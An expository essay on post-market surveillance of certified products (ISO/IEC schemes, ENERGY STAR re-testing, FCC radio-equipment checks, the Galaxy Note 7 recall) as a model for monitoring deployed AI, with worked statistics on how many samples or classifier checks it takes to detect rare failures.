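# Post-market surveillance of certified products as a model for monitoring deployed AI

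## What a product certificate promises after it is issued

Product certification is an independent organisation's assessment and attestation that a product meets stated requirements, usually those of a published standard. The organisation is called a certification body. Shops, regulators and buyers rely on certificates because most of them cannot test an electrical appliance or a medical device themselves.

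A certification body assesses a product at one moment, but the maker may go on producing it for years, with new suppliers and small changes to the design. Many certification bodies therefore repeat parts of the original assessment after they issue the certificate, which stays valid only as long as the product keeps passing. The trade calls these repeat checks surveillance. Standards bodies are now working out how to certify artificial intelligence (AI) systems. A company can change an AI system overnight for all of its users, so surveillance may matter more for AI than for appliances.

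Two standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) describe how certification works. ISO/IEC 17067 contains only recommendations for designing a certification scheme, meaning the rules for certifying a particular kind of product. ISO/IEC 17065 lists what a certification body must do.

### From application to certificate

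ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2013), the current edition of 17067, divides certification into six functions: selection, determination, review, decision, attestation and, where the scheme requires it, surveillance.

Selection is the planning stage. The kettle's maker applies to a certification body, names the model and the factory, and sends drawings and a parts list. They agree on which safety standard applies, and the certification body decides how many kettles it needs and where they should come from.

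Determination means gathering facts. A laboratory lets the kettle boil dry to see whether the cut-out works, checks whether current leaks to the metal body, and pulls on the cord. An inspector may also visit the factory or examine the design on paper.

A reviewer then checks whether the evidence in the file is good enough, including whether the laboratory tested the right model, against the right standard, with enough samples. The decision to grant or refuse the certificate follows from this review. One person may do both, but under ISO/IEC 17065, which the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) reproduces in a checklist, that person must not have taken part in the evaluation, which includes testing.

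Attestation is the step in which the certification body issues the certificate. The certificate gives the maker's name, the scope of the certification, the date and any expiry date. The body may also license the maker to print the certification mark on the product.

The draft revision of ISO/IEC 17067 (ISO/IEC, 2025) distinguishes a test result, which applies only to the items tested, from a statement of conformity, which can cover the whole product. For example, the laboratory may have tested three kettles, while the certificate covers a model that the factory will make by the hundred thousand. Applying the test results to the rest assumes that the factory keeps making the same kettle. The draft also warns that the certificate is not, by itself, a legal guarantee.

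Surveillance checks that assumption. ISO/IEC define it as the "systematic iteration of conformity assessment activities" that keeps the statement of conformity valid. For the kettle, the certification body might take fresh samples every year, repeat some of the tests, and send the results through review and decision again. It must also consider changes the maker introduces, such as a cheaper thermostat, and decide whether they require a new evaluation. When it confirms a failure, its options range from closer surveillance to withdrawing the certificate.

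The revision of ISO/IEC 17067 was still a final draft in mid-2026. ISO lists it in the approval phase, and *ISO/IEC FDIS 17067*, the entry from the Serbian standards institute (ISS), dates that stage to 18 May 2026. The new edition will cover conformity assessment in general, not just products, but the draft leaves the product schemes unchanged. ISO/IEC 17065 is also under revision. According to the Japanese Standards Association (JSA) report *令和8年度第2回ISO上層委員会報告会* (2026), its final draft had not gone to a vote by 10 July 2026, and the changes mostly concern terminology, common clauses and references.

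### Which checks follow the certificate

Every scheme includes the first five functions. The differences lie in the surveillance, and some schemes have none at all.

Scheme type 1a covers the least. The certification body tests one or more samples and certifies the design they represent, known as the type. Its attestation does not cover the kettles made afterwards, so the certificate does not give buyers independent confirmation that their own kettle conforms. The maker may use the certificate as a basis for declaring that those kettles conform, but that declaration is the maker's own.

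Types 2 to 5 add surveillance in different combinations, which the table shows as ISO/IEC describe them. (Type 1b, for certifying a single batch, and type 6, for services and processes, are left out.)

| Scheme type | Samples from the market | Samples from the factory | Assessment of the production process | Audit of the management system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | No | No | No |
| 2 | Yes | No | No | No |
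| 3 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| 4 | One source or both | One source or both | Yes | No |
| 5 | One source or both | One source or both | One check or both | One check or both |

A management system, in the last column, is the maker's set of procedures for tasks such as approving suppliers and handling complaints. Type 5 is the combination that ISO/IEC describe as "often used and well-tried". It also requires more of the maker at the start. European Accreditation's *Question 39.6 Evidence before certification decision* (2020) requires a certification body to evaluate at least some elements of the production process or the management system before granting a type 5 certificate. A product test report alone is not enough, even if the body already knows the product.

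A certification mark on a kettle gives a buyer more assurance than a type certificate alone. Under ISO/IEC 17065, a certification body that lets a maker keep using its mark on a certified type of product must set up surveillance, including periodic checks of products that carry the mark. Type 1a certification involves no surveillance, so it does not include the right to use a mark.

Samples can come from the market or the factory, and ISO/IEC describe the trade-off. A market sample can show how distribution has affected the product. A kettle, for example, may have stood in a damp warehouse, or an importer may have fitted a different plug. But market sampling can take a lot of resources, and by the time the certification body finds a serious fault, the kettles are already in shops and kitchens, which limits what anyone can do about it. A factory sample does not show the effects of distribution,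 but it may allow the maker to fix a bad thermostat before most of the kettles leave the building. A scheme can use both, but this duplicates work for products that distribution does not affect.

Another advantage of market samples, which ISO/IEC leave out of this comparison, is that the maker does not supply them. A factory that knows an inspector is coming for samples can prepare good ones. In the 2025 draft, ISO/IEC come closer to this point by recommending surveillance strong enough to "counteract pressures or incentives to not fulfil specified requirements". They also note that the balance between assurance and cost can decide whether anybody uses the scheme. Certification is often voluntary, so a scheme that is too expensive may end up with no products in it.

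### Three activities with similar names

People often confuse the certification body's surveillance with two other activities, both of which can go on without any certificate.

If the kettle's thermostat starts to stick after a year of use, the maker will probably learn of it first, from returned kettles and complaints. When the maker collects and reviews such evidence, this is called post-market monitoring. The certification body may well miss the fault, because a new kettle from a shop or a factory would still pass. If it does find out, it can suspend or withdraw the certificate, but its power comes from an agreement with the maker and covers only the certificate and the mark. A market surveillance authority, which is a government body, can check any product on sale, certified or not, and can order the maker to correct, withdraw or recall the kettle.

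The terms for this work are easy to confuse. WHO's *Guidance for post-market surveillance and market surveillance of medical devices* uses "post-market surveillance" for the manufacturer's work and "market surveillance" for the regulator's. European AI law calls the maker's part "post-market monitoring", which is clearer.

The maker has the most evidence but also the most reason to play it down. The certification body is independent but sees only a handful of samples. The authority can compel people to act, but it has a whole market to cover and cannot look closely at most of it. If the three share information, one may catch a fault that another misses.

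### The parts of a deployed AI system

A deployed AI system is a model together with the instructions, filters, tools and serving software through which people use it. In a bank's customer-service chatbot, for example, the model is a very large set of numbers, learned from data, that a computer uses to produce a reply to a piece of text. The bank or its supplier adds standing instructions (discuss only banking, never give tax advice), filters that block certain requests and replies, and tools that let the model look up a balance or search the help pages. The serving software connects these parts and determines which version of the model is used and how much randomness goes into the reply.

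A change to any of these parts can change the chatbot's behaviour, even if nobody touches the model. A customer can therefore learn only so much about the chatbot from an assessment of the model alone, and a certificate has to specify exactly what it covers. At present there is no agreed way of doing that. *ISO/IEC NP 26741 Information technology*, a proposal for a new standard that the British Standards Institution (BSI) has put out for comment, attempts to supply one. It cites adaptive behaviour, probabilistic outputs and complex interactions between software, hardware, models, data and operating environments, and says that assessors now describe AI systems so differently that their results are hard to compare.

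The same features explain why a test before release does not settle how the system will behave in use. Because its outputs are probabilistic, the chatbot may handle a request properly nineteen times and badly on the twentieth, so a single pass is weak evidence. Users also send far more requests than testers can, in phrasings and combinations that no tester thought of. The system's surroundings change too. For example, a tool that searches the web will return different pages next month. And the provider keeps changing the system, sometimes to fix a fault that users have found.

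A kettle is much easier to certify than a general-purpose chatbot. It heats water, and engineers have known for decades most of the ways it can hurt somebody. Nobody has a comparable list for a chatbot. Testing before release is still worthwhile because it should catch a system that fails often, but it is much worse at catching failures that are rare or that arise only after an update.

ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2024), a June 2024 working draft of international guidance on AI certification, asks how far a company can patch a certified AI system before it needs a new assessment, and adds, "Not sure how to tackle this." It also asks whether AI certification is really type 1, since a particular AI system may be both the type and the only unit of it.

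That comparison works only if the system doesn't change after the test. For a system that changes every few weeks, scheme type 6, which is meant for services and processes, may be a better match. The 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 17067 recommends that type 6 schemes include periodic assessments of the service and periodic audits of the management system. The draft also allows continuous surveillance through automated monitoring, which is easier to imagine for software that already runs on the provider's computers than for kettles.

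How much weight the management audit should carry is disputed. Some contributors to the ISO/IEC working draft favoured a "joint certification", with one certificate for the AI system as a product and another for the organisation's AI management system under a separate standard, ISO/IEC 42001. Others objected that this standard lets an organisation set its own objectives and carry out its own risk assessment, which may fall short of what outsiders would accept. The objection seems right as far as it goes. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows that an auditor has looked at how a company manages AI, not that a particular chatbot gives safe answers. But an audit can cover how the company handles updates and complaints, which a test of the chatbot's replies would not reveal, so there is a case for having both.

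### The EU AI Act

Many of these questions will become practical under the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. The Act is meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, and to give the EU a single set of rules for AI. It bans a few uses and places the heaviest duties on providers of "high-risk" systems. These include systems that help decide who gets a job or a loan, and AI inside certain products that other EU safety laws already cover.

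The provider of a high-risk system must complete a conformity assessment before putting it on the market. Afterwards it must carry out post-market monitoring and report serious incidents, and national market surveillance authorities can step in. For most uses on the Act's high-risk list, however, the provider may do the conformity assessment itself, in which case no certification body oversees the system afterwards unless the provider volunteers for it.

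These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 and August 2027, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. They will now start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk list and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside products under other safety laws, according to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (National Law Review, July 2026).

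The 2024 working draft of the guidance for certifiers has become a full draft standard, ISO/IEC 42007. It is open for public comment until 3 November 2026, according to the entry from DIN, the German standards institute (*ISO/IEC DIS 42007*, 2026). DAkkS, the body that accredits certifiers in Germany, expects publication in late 2027, about when the first high-risk duties begin.

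## Buying certified products and testing them again

The most direct way to check a certified product is to obtain one and repeat the test it passed. Two American programmes do this every year under detailed public rules. One covers ENERGY STAR, a voluntary label for energy-efficient products. The other covers equipment that emits radio energy, such as phones and wireless earbuds, most of which needs approval before it can be sold in the United States.

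### How ENERGY STAR re-tests products

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) started ENERGY STAR in 1992 and manages it with the Department of Energy (DOE). In a 2025 filing, EPA counted more than 45,000 certified models from about 1,500 manufacturers. Since 2011 every product has needed a certificate from an independent certification body, according to the Congressional Research Service's *ENERGY STAR Program* (2026). Each year these bodies re-test some of the models they certified, a process the programme calls verification testing.

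At the start of each year, the certification body counts the models it has certified in each category. ENERGY STAR currently requires it to test at least 10% of them in most categories, including boilers, clothes washers and refrigerators, and at least 5% in others, such as computers and windows. A family of similar models counts as one model, as does a product sold under several brand names.

EPA may nominate up to half of the models for testing, and the certification body picks the rest at random. The Congressional Research Service lists some reasons for targeting a model: it has failed before, it sells in large numbers, a consumer group has referred it, or a competitor has asked for a check.

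Next, the certification body buys the product. Under EPA's *Standard Operating Procedure for Certification and Verification of Products* (2025), it should buy a unit still sealed for sale, from a shop or online retailer where possible, and go to the manufacturer only if no retailer has one. The brand owner pays for the testing and may know that it is coming, but has already shipped the box that the certification body picks. The certification body is supposed to try retailers named by the brand owner first, which is a small weakness because a dishonest company can cheat more easily if it can guess the shop.

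EPA's *ENERGY STAR Verification Testing Supplement* (2022) makes exceptions for products that are very expensive, made to order or otherwise hard to buy, such as commercial ovens and computer servers. The certification body can take these from the production line and watch the manufacturer test them in its own laboratory. If a model is no longer on sale, the certification body tries another member of the same family. If there is none, it removes the model from the certified list and picks a different one from the same company. The company must then confirm that all its other certified models are still available.

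For ordinary products, the test must take place in an independent, EPA-recognised laboratory in North America, unless EPA agrees otherwise. This is stricter than the original certification, for which a company can use its own laboratory. The requirements themselves are the same both times.

### What counts as a failure

If a product needed only one test for certification, one unit has to meet the specification when the product is tested again. Federal test methods for other products, including many household appliances, use at least two units. For these products, EPA's *ENERGY STAR Verification Testing for Certification Bodies* (2024) sets out a two-step procedure.

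The certification body buys four units at once and tests one. If that unit meets the limit, or misses it by less than 5%, the model passes. Otherwise the laboratory tests the other three, and the manufacturer does not learn the first result until all four tests are finished.

The laboratory then calculates the mean of the four results and their standard deviation, *s*, which measures how much they differ. For a limit *L* on energy consumption, the model passes if the mean is no higher than the smaller of these two numbers:

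- 1.05 × *L*
- *L* + 3.182 × *s*/√4

The first number is a flat 5% tolerance. The second allows for chance differences between units, and 3.182 is the standard statistical multiplier for a sample of four at the confidence level EPA uses. The calculation is reversed for efficiency, where higher is better.

Suppose the limit for a refrigerator is 400 kilowatt-hours a year, and the four units tested use 424, 414, 420 and 418. Their mean is 419, which is within the 5% tolerance. But the results vary so little that chance is unlikely to explain the excess. The ceiling based on their variation is about 407, so the model fails. Now suppose the four units use 424, 384, 412 and 396. Their mean is 404, and the results vary much more, so the 5% tolerance sets the ceiling, at 420. This model passes, even though two of the four units use more than the limit.

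EPA says the programme is meant to ensure that all units of a model meet the requirements. The four-unit test can't establish that, because its result depends on the average. It is good at finding a model whose units are all somewhat worse than promised.

When a product model fails, the certification body tells EPA within two business days, and only afterwards tells the company. The company has 20 days to respond. EPA then decides whether to disqualify the model, which would then lose the label.

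### Reading the 2023 results

According to EPA's *ENERGY STAR Labeled Products*, certification bodies tested 1,218 models in 2023, and EPA disqualified 74 of them. Forty-five of those were lighting products (25 light fittings, 18 LED lamps and 2 sets of decorative lights). EPA reports a compliance rate of 94%, which is the share of tested models that it did not disqualify.

The 6% failure rate can't be applied to all ENERGY STAR products, because some models are chosen for testing on the basis of their makers' poor records. For example, a certification body might have 1,000 certified models, 50 of which would fail a test. It tests 100 models, of which EPA nominated 50 because their makers have poor records and the other 50 were drawn at random. Ten of the nominated models fail, as do about two of the randomly drawn ones. The certification body therefore reports 12 failures in 100 tests, more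 than twice the true rate of 5%.

Nominations could also lower the figure, for example if EPA picks bestsellers and these are better made than average. The published totals do not separate nominated models from randomly selected ones, so an analyst cannot correct for either effect. The random half would be a much better basis for an estimate, although an analyst would still have to allow for testing rates that vary by category. Even then, the result would be a share of models, which could be quite different from the share of products in people's homes because some models sell far more than others.

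Targeting still makes sense if the aim is to find bad products and remove them from the list. DOE runs a separate, publicly funded testing programme that selects no models at random. But a regulator that wants to know how well certification is working also needs a random sample, and should publish those results separately.

The two aims can get mixed up, as they did with light bulbs. According to ENERGY STAR's page on programme integrity, EPA found that bulbs failed unusually often and increased its oversight of brands whose suppliers had high disqualification rates. Some of the 45 lighting disqualifications may therefore reflect closer scrutiny. Outside lighting, EPA disqualified 29 models in a year when certification bodies tested 1,086.

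The disqualifications in a given year also do not all come from that year's tests. EPA notes that some models disqualified in 2023 may have failed in an earlier round of testing. Disqualification can take longer when a company disputes a failure and EPA needs extra time to resolve the question, and tests of how long a lamp lasts are slow. EPA disqualified 18 LED lamps in 2023, but certification bodies tested only 21 lamps that year. It seems more likely that many of the 18 failed tests in earlier years than that nearly all of the 21 failed.

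EPA's *2015 Program Compliance CB Webinar* (2015) reports that not every failure ends in disqualification either. In 2014, according to the same presentation, certification bodies tested 2,070 products and EPA disqualified 58 models, or just under 3%. The 2023 figure is about twice as high. Products could have gotten worse, but the difference could also come from a change in which models EPA nominated or from a backlog of old cases.

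The 2023 summary was still the latest on the programme's website in May 2026. Later figures would not be directly comparable, because EPA's *2024 ENERGY STAR Verification Testing by Product Category* (2023) no longer includes lamps or most light fittings, and EPA ended nearly all of its specifications for them at the end of 2024. EPA and DOE plan to finish transferring the programme's main management to DOE by July 2027.

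### How certification bodies re-test radio equipment

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates equipment that emits radio energy, to keep devices from interfering with each other or exposing people to too much radiation. If a device needs certification, a recognised laboratory measures it and writes a report. A certification body reviews the report and grants the approval, which carries an identification number called an FCC ID. There are 39 of these bodies, according to the FCC's *Promoting the Integrity and Security of Telecommunications Certification Bodies* (2026), an order adopted in April.

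FCC rules require each certification body to test samples of the products it has approved, but do not set the number. The customary 5% comes from guidance by the agency's engineering office. According to *KDB 610077 Market Surveillance Overview* (Tannahill, 2022), a presentation by a member of the FCC's laboratory staff, the certification body tests devices each calendar year equal to 5% of the approvals it has granted for radio and similar equipment. For tests of human exposure to radio energy, the rate is 1%. Checking the label and the manual does not count as a test.

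The certification body chooses which devices to test. Tannahill suggests that it consider new technologies, unfamiliar test laboratories and a product's history, and the mix of devices should roughly match the mix of approvals. The FCC can also tell it to get a particular device, for instance after a complaint. Choosing devices this way is a sensible way to look for problems, but like EPA's nominations, it does not produce a representative sample.

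ENERGY STAR's certification bodies have to try to get the product from a shop first, but those working for the FCC can ask the company for a sample, ask it for a voucher to obtain one from the market, or buy one. Asking for a sample is the weakest option because the company chooses the unit. If the company refuses to provide one, the FCC can block its future approvals.

The laboratory does not have to repeat every test, but the certification body must cover the requirements the device is most likely to fail and compare the results with the original approval. If it finds a violation, it immediately tells the FCC and the company, and within 30 days it reports what the company is doing about it.

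Even the 5% quota is awkward to meet, because certification bodies cannot know until the end of December how many approvals they will have granted that year, and may then find that they have tested too few devices. In the April order, the FCC told its engineering office to address this in revised procedures. It also wants significant violations made public. One testing company, SGS North America, had suggested that the FCC select the cases itself and write to the companies directly. The FCC agreed that it should take a more active role but did not commit to that arrangement.

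### Whether a different laboratory does the second test

In *OET Seeks Comment on Revisions to Post-Market Surveillance Procedures* (2026), issued on 20 May, the FCC's engineering office acknowledges that most surveillance tests take place at the same laboratory that tested the device for its original approval. It asks whether some should take place elsewhere, perhaps at the certification body's own laboratory.

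Having the original laboratory repeat the test has some advantages. It already has the right equipment and knows the device, and a difference between the two results is less likely to come from a difference in method. An honest laboratory should notice if the maker has switched to a worse component since the approval. But a mistake in the laboratory's method will probably appear in both tests, and a laboratory that invented the first result has a strong incentive to confirm it.

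Three weeks later, the FCC announced a case that shows this concern is real. The FCC's *In Latest ‘Bad Labs’ Move, Chairman Carr Announces Enforcement Action* (2026) describes 33 FCC IDs that apparently relied on identical test reports, often for completely different products. All the reports came from SLG-CPC, a laboratory in Dongguan, China. When the FCC confronted the laboratory, it admitted submitting falsified reports and blamed "inadequate, non-systematic review procedures carried out by the review staff". The FCC began proceedings to withdraw its recognition of the laboratory.

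Some of the devices with copied test data may have met the limits, but the reports were no evidence that they did. If a certification body had sent one of these devices back to SLG-CPC for surveillance, a second report from the same laboratory would have been very weak evidence. A different laboratory could have measured the device and found that its results did not match the original report.

Re-testing would still have been a slow way to uncover the scheme. At a rate of 5%, certification bodies would test only one or two of 33 devices in a year, and the FCC's announcement gives no sign that surveillance testing led to the discovery. Comparing the reports can expose every copied report without anyone buying a device. Doing both would make sense, since comparing reports would not catch a laboratory that makes up new numbers each time.

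Using a second laboratory is also not enough to make a re-test independent. The certification body that arranges the re-test granted the original approval, so a failure may embarrass it, and it may not want to lose the manufacturer as a customer. The FCC had earlier asked whether to stop certification bodies from reviewing tests by laboratories under the same ownership. ENERGY STAR has a similar problem, because the certification body runs the re-test and the brand owner pays for it. ENERGY STAR's requirement for an independent laboratory helps, but that laboratory may be the same one that tested the product the first time.

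The May request raises two other ideas that could make the tests more informative. One is to test some devices "out of the box". At present, testers often rely on a test mode supplied by the manufacturer, which might, for example, make a device transmit steadily on a chosen channel. This makes measurements easier to repeat, but a customer's device runs on its ordinary software, which may use different power settings. An out-of-the-box test would measure something closer to what the customer gets. (It would also make life harder for a product designed to recognise a test.)

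The other idea is to test the devices whose approved power is closest to the legal limit, since a small change in manufacturing could push them over it. This would probably find more violations per test, but the failure rate among these devices would be a poor estimate of the rate among other devices.

The period for comments and replies ended on 6 July 2026. The FCC does not appear to have published revised surveillance procedures since, but it has acted on laboratories. On 29 October it voted to block Chinese laboratories from testing American equipment (Neenan, 2026, *FCC Votes to Block Chinese Labs from Testing U.S. Equipment*). The ban takes effect in December 2028 and covers laboratories and certification bodies in any country that denies American laboratories reciprocal treatment, according to Evertiq's *FCC votes to ban all Chinese labs from testing US electronics* (2026). In November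 the FCC also removed a Shenzhen laboratory from the programme because of a state-owned stake (D'Attaray, 2026, *FCC Removes Chinese Lab From Device Testing Program Over State-Owned Stake*).

These decisions will change where testing happens. Laboratories in the United States tested only 3.6% of newly approved devices in 2024, and those in countries with mutual recognition agreements tested another 12.5%. The decisions concern ownership and trade, and do not settle whether a second laboratory should check the first one's work, since a laboratory in the United States can also copy a report.

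### The faults that re-testing catches

Buying and re-testing works best for a defect that is present in most units of a model and that a fixed test can measure. For example, if a refrigerator model has an inefficient compressor, nearly every unit will use too much electricity, so it hardly matters which one the certification body buys. The test is the same each time and gives a number to compare with the limit. A radio whose power is set too high at the factory is just as easy to catch, provided the tester tests it the way customers use it.

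The certification body still has to select the model, which may take years if it picks 5% or 10% of models annually. After that, testing one unit or a handful is usually enough to find a fault. But if the fault affects only one refrigerator in a thousand, the tester will almost certainly buy only good ones.

The same goes for a chatbot that gives out a wrong emergency number. A tester who knows to ask for the number will find the fault at once if it happens every time, but probably won't find it in a few dozen tries if it happens once in ten thousand conversations.

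## How many samples it takes to find a rare failure

If the chatbot gives out a wrong emergency number once in ten thousand conversations, a tester who asks for the number 50 times has about a 0.5% chance of seeing the mistake. A formula gives this chance for any failure rate and number of tries.

### The basic formulas

Let *p* be the failure rate, meaning the share of uses, or of units, in which the failure occurs. A single trial goes well with probability 1 − *p*. If the trials are independent, so that the result of one has no bearing on the next, all *n* of them go well with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of seeing at least one failure, called the detection probability, is whatever remains:

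- detection probability = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

A tester who wants to know how large a sample to take can set this equal to the desired confidence *C* and solve for *n*:

- *n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *p*)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. For 95% confidence and a failure rate of 1%, the calculation is −2.996 divided by −0.01005, or 298.07, so the tester needs 299 trials. Medical-device makers use the same formula to check their inspection methods. *Navigating the EU AI Act* (Zanon Diaz, Brennan and Corcoran, 2025) gives 95% confidence and 99% reliability as typical values for high-risk inspections, which means 299 trials without a mistake.

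When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, and ln(0.05) is very close to −3, so the sample size for 95% confidence is about 3/*p*. If *n* independent trials show no failure, the same approximation gives a 95% upper limit on the failure rate of about 3/*n*, which is known as the rule of three. After 300 trials without a failure, a tester can say that the failure rate is probably below 1%, but not that it is near zero.

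The table shows the detection probability for a range of failure rates and sample sizes.

| Failure rate | 100 trials | 1,000 trials | 10,000 trials | 1 million trials | Trials for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% | 29,956 |
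| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% | over 99.9% | about 300,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 63% | about 3 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 9.5% | about 30 million |

Finding a failure that is ten times rarer requires a sample ten times larger. A sample of 1,000 trials will miss a one-in-1,000 failure more than a third of the time.

When a failure is far too rare for a sample to detect, finding no failures gives almost no information about its actual probability. Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that random sampling will then nearly always give an estimate of zero, whether the true probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰.

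### The Galaxy Note 7

Samsung began selling the Galaxy Note 7 phone in August 2016, and some soon caught fire. The company announced a worldwide recall at the start of September. The head of its mobile business, Koh Dong-jin, said that customers had made 35 claims and that the battery problem affected 24 phones per million, according to Android Police (2016).

The failure rate was about one phone in 42,000. A laboratory would have had to test about 125,000 phones for a 95% chance of seeing one fail. If a certification body had bought four phones, as ENERGY STAR's certification bodies do with some appliances, its chance of seeing a failure would have been about 1 in 10,000.

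Samsung's rate is uncertain. Display Daily's *Samsung Delays Note7 Shipments After Users Report Exploding Batteries* puts the recall at 2.5 million phones, and 35 claims among that many phones is only 14 per million. Samsung presumably divided by a smaller number of phones or allowed for faults that had not shown up yet.

American figures were higher. In mid-September Samsung had 92 reports of overheating among the 1 million phones it was recalling in the United States, according to Fortune (2016). In October it recalled the replacement phones too, and the US Consumer Product Safety Commission's notice *Samsung Expands Recall of Galaxy Note7 Smartphones* (2016) gives 96 reports for about 1.9 million phones, or roughly 50 per million. (The October total includes 23 new reports but is only four higher than September's, so somebody probably removed some earlier reports.) Even at 92 per million,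 a laboratory would have needed to test about 33,000 phones.

It would also have had to use them much as customers did, since a battery that survives one charge may fail after several weeks. Samsung did something like this only after the fires, with over 700 engineers. AnandTech's *Samsung Reveals Root Cause of Galaxy Note7 Battery Fires* describes a large facility that charged and discharged phones automatically, where Samsung tested 200,000 phones and 30,000 batteries until it reproduced the failures. At 24 faults per million, 200,000 phones should include about five bad ones. But no certification body could routinely do this for every phone model. Customers found the problem first because they were using far more phones, which is a good reason to take their complaints seriously as evidence.

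### One bad conversation in a million

If an AI service fails seriously in one conversation per million, an assessor who reads a random sample of 10,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of finding even one failure. Yet if the service handles 10 million conversations a day, it will have ten serious failures a day on average.

If a sample of 10,000 outputs contains no failures, the rule of three shows only that the failure rate is probably below 300 per million. A system that produces 10 million outputs a day could still fail almost 3,000 times a day at that rate.

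To have a 95% chance of finding one failure, the assessor needs about 3 million conversations. At two minutes each, reading them would take 100,000 hours, or about 50 years of full-time work. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues write in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) that because so many people use language models, failures nobody saw during development are likely to become prominent after release.

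### When the detector makes mistakes

A company could have software read the conversations instead. This solves the problem of volume, but the software will sometimes be wrong.

Suppose a classifier (a program that sorts conversations into suspicious and harmless) checks 10 million conversations, ten of which contain the serious failure. It catches 90% of real failures and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless conversations. It flags nine real failures and about 10,000 harmless conversations, so a reviewer who opens a flagged conversation has a less than 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a real failure.

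This is still much better than having no classifier. Reading 10,000 conversations at two minutes each takes about 330 hours, which is feasible. But anyone who counts every flag as a failure will overestimate the failure rate about a thousandfold, and a reviewer who has dismissed a thousand false alarms may well dismiss the real failure too.

A second classifier could check the first one's flags. If it is equally accurate and makes its mistakes independently, only about ten false alarms will remain, alongside eight real failures. But the two classifiers will probably misclassify the same conversations, such as one where a novelist asks for help with a murder scene.

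Software engineers ran into this problem decades ago, when they hoped that separately written programs would fail on different inputs. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* describes an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), is that some inputs are harder than others, so even programs with nothing in common tend to fail on the same ones.

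A classifier may also be unable to detect a particular kind of failure, in which case a larger sample doesn't help. Littlewood and Strigini return to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and note that faster computers had made very extensive simulated testing feasible. The main doubt then is whether the test set-up is right, including the method for deciding which outputs are correct. Similarly, running millions of test conversations with an AI system is much easier than judging them reliably.

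### Trials that are not independent

All the calculations so far assume independent trials. Charging one phone 125,000 times is different from charging 125,000 phones once each, because a phone with a good battery will probably pass every time.

The equivalent mistake is less obvious with an AI service. Suppose one user in 10,000 has an unusual combination of settings that makes 1% of their conversations go wrong, and nobody else has any trouble. If everyone uses the service equally, the overall failure rate is one per million. Consider two ways of sampling a million conversations:

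- An assessor who takes one conversation from each of a million users has a 63% chance of finding a failure.
- An assessor who takes 1,000 conversations from each of 1,000 users has only about a 9.5% chance, because the sample will probably not include a single affected user.

Both samples contain one failure on average, but the second, a million conversations from 1,000 users, usually contains none and occasionally about ten. If the assessor finds no failures in it, the rule of three gives an upper limit of three failures per million. That limit is much too low, because for this kind of fault the sample amounts to 1,000 independent tests rather than a million.

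Similarly, sending the same prompt many times shows how much the replies vary, but not what happens when somebody phrases the request differently. For a failure that depends on phrasing, 1,000 different prompts are much more informative than one prompt sent 1,000 times.

### Failures in a small group

Littlewood and Strigini observe that reliability varies considerably between users of the same software. An average can therefore hide a serious problem. For example, a chatbot might fail only in one language, which accounts for one in 1,000 conversations, and fail in one in 1,000 of those. The overall failure rate is again one per million, but the rate for speakers of that language is a thousand times higher.

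If the assessor suspects that language, sampling about 3,000 conversations in it gives a 95% chance of finding the failure, compared with 3 million from the service as a whole. Dividing the population into groups and sampling each one separately is called stratified sampling. A later section explains how to use it on production traffic, the real requests that users send.

But the assessor has to know which group to look at. If any of 1,000 equally large groups could be the affected one, testing 3,000 conversations in each takes 3 million, so grouping doesn't reduce the number needed. The problem is worse if the failure depends on something the assessor didn't use to define the groups. For example, sorting conversations by language won't isolate a failure that depends on how long the conversation has lasted.

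The Note 7 had groups of this kind because its batteries came from two suppliers. Display Daily cites an estimate that one of them made 65% of the batteries. If the original fault affected only that supplier's batteries, the failure rate among those phones was about 37 per million. A laboratory that knew this could have tested about 81,000 phones instead of 125,000. The saving is modest because the affected group is large. Stratified sampling is most useful when the group is small and somebody already has a reason to suspect it.

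### The argument that testing cannot prove extreme reliability

In the early 1990s, engineers asked whether testing could ever show that an airliner's software was safe enough. The usual requirement for civil aircraft was less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini cite a calculation that even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. The requirement covers only one of the many systems on an aircraft.

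Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average, a single copy would run for 1.14 million years before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the expected wait would be 114 years.

Butler and Finelli also considered whether fixing bugs along the way would help. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input was 98% after one bug was removed and 0.08% after six were. Assuming that this trend would continue, they estimated that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to make the program reliable enough. Finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years, because the remaining bugs almost never cause a failure.

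Repairing a fault can introduce a worse one, and Littlewood and Strigini see no way to rule this out except by running the repaired software for a long time. This matters a lot for AI services that change every few weeks, because evidence about one version may not apply to the next.

Engineers also hoped to build an extremely reliable system from several moderately reliable ones. If three programs each fail once in a million inputs, independently of one another, and the majority decides, the system will fail about three times in a trillion. But this calculation assumes independence, which Knight and Leveson's experiment contradicted. Butler and Finelli show that engineers who assume independence could test a system for 100 years, never see two programs fail together, and still overestimate its reliability by a factor of several hundred.

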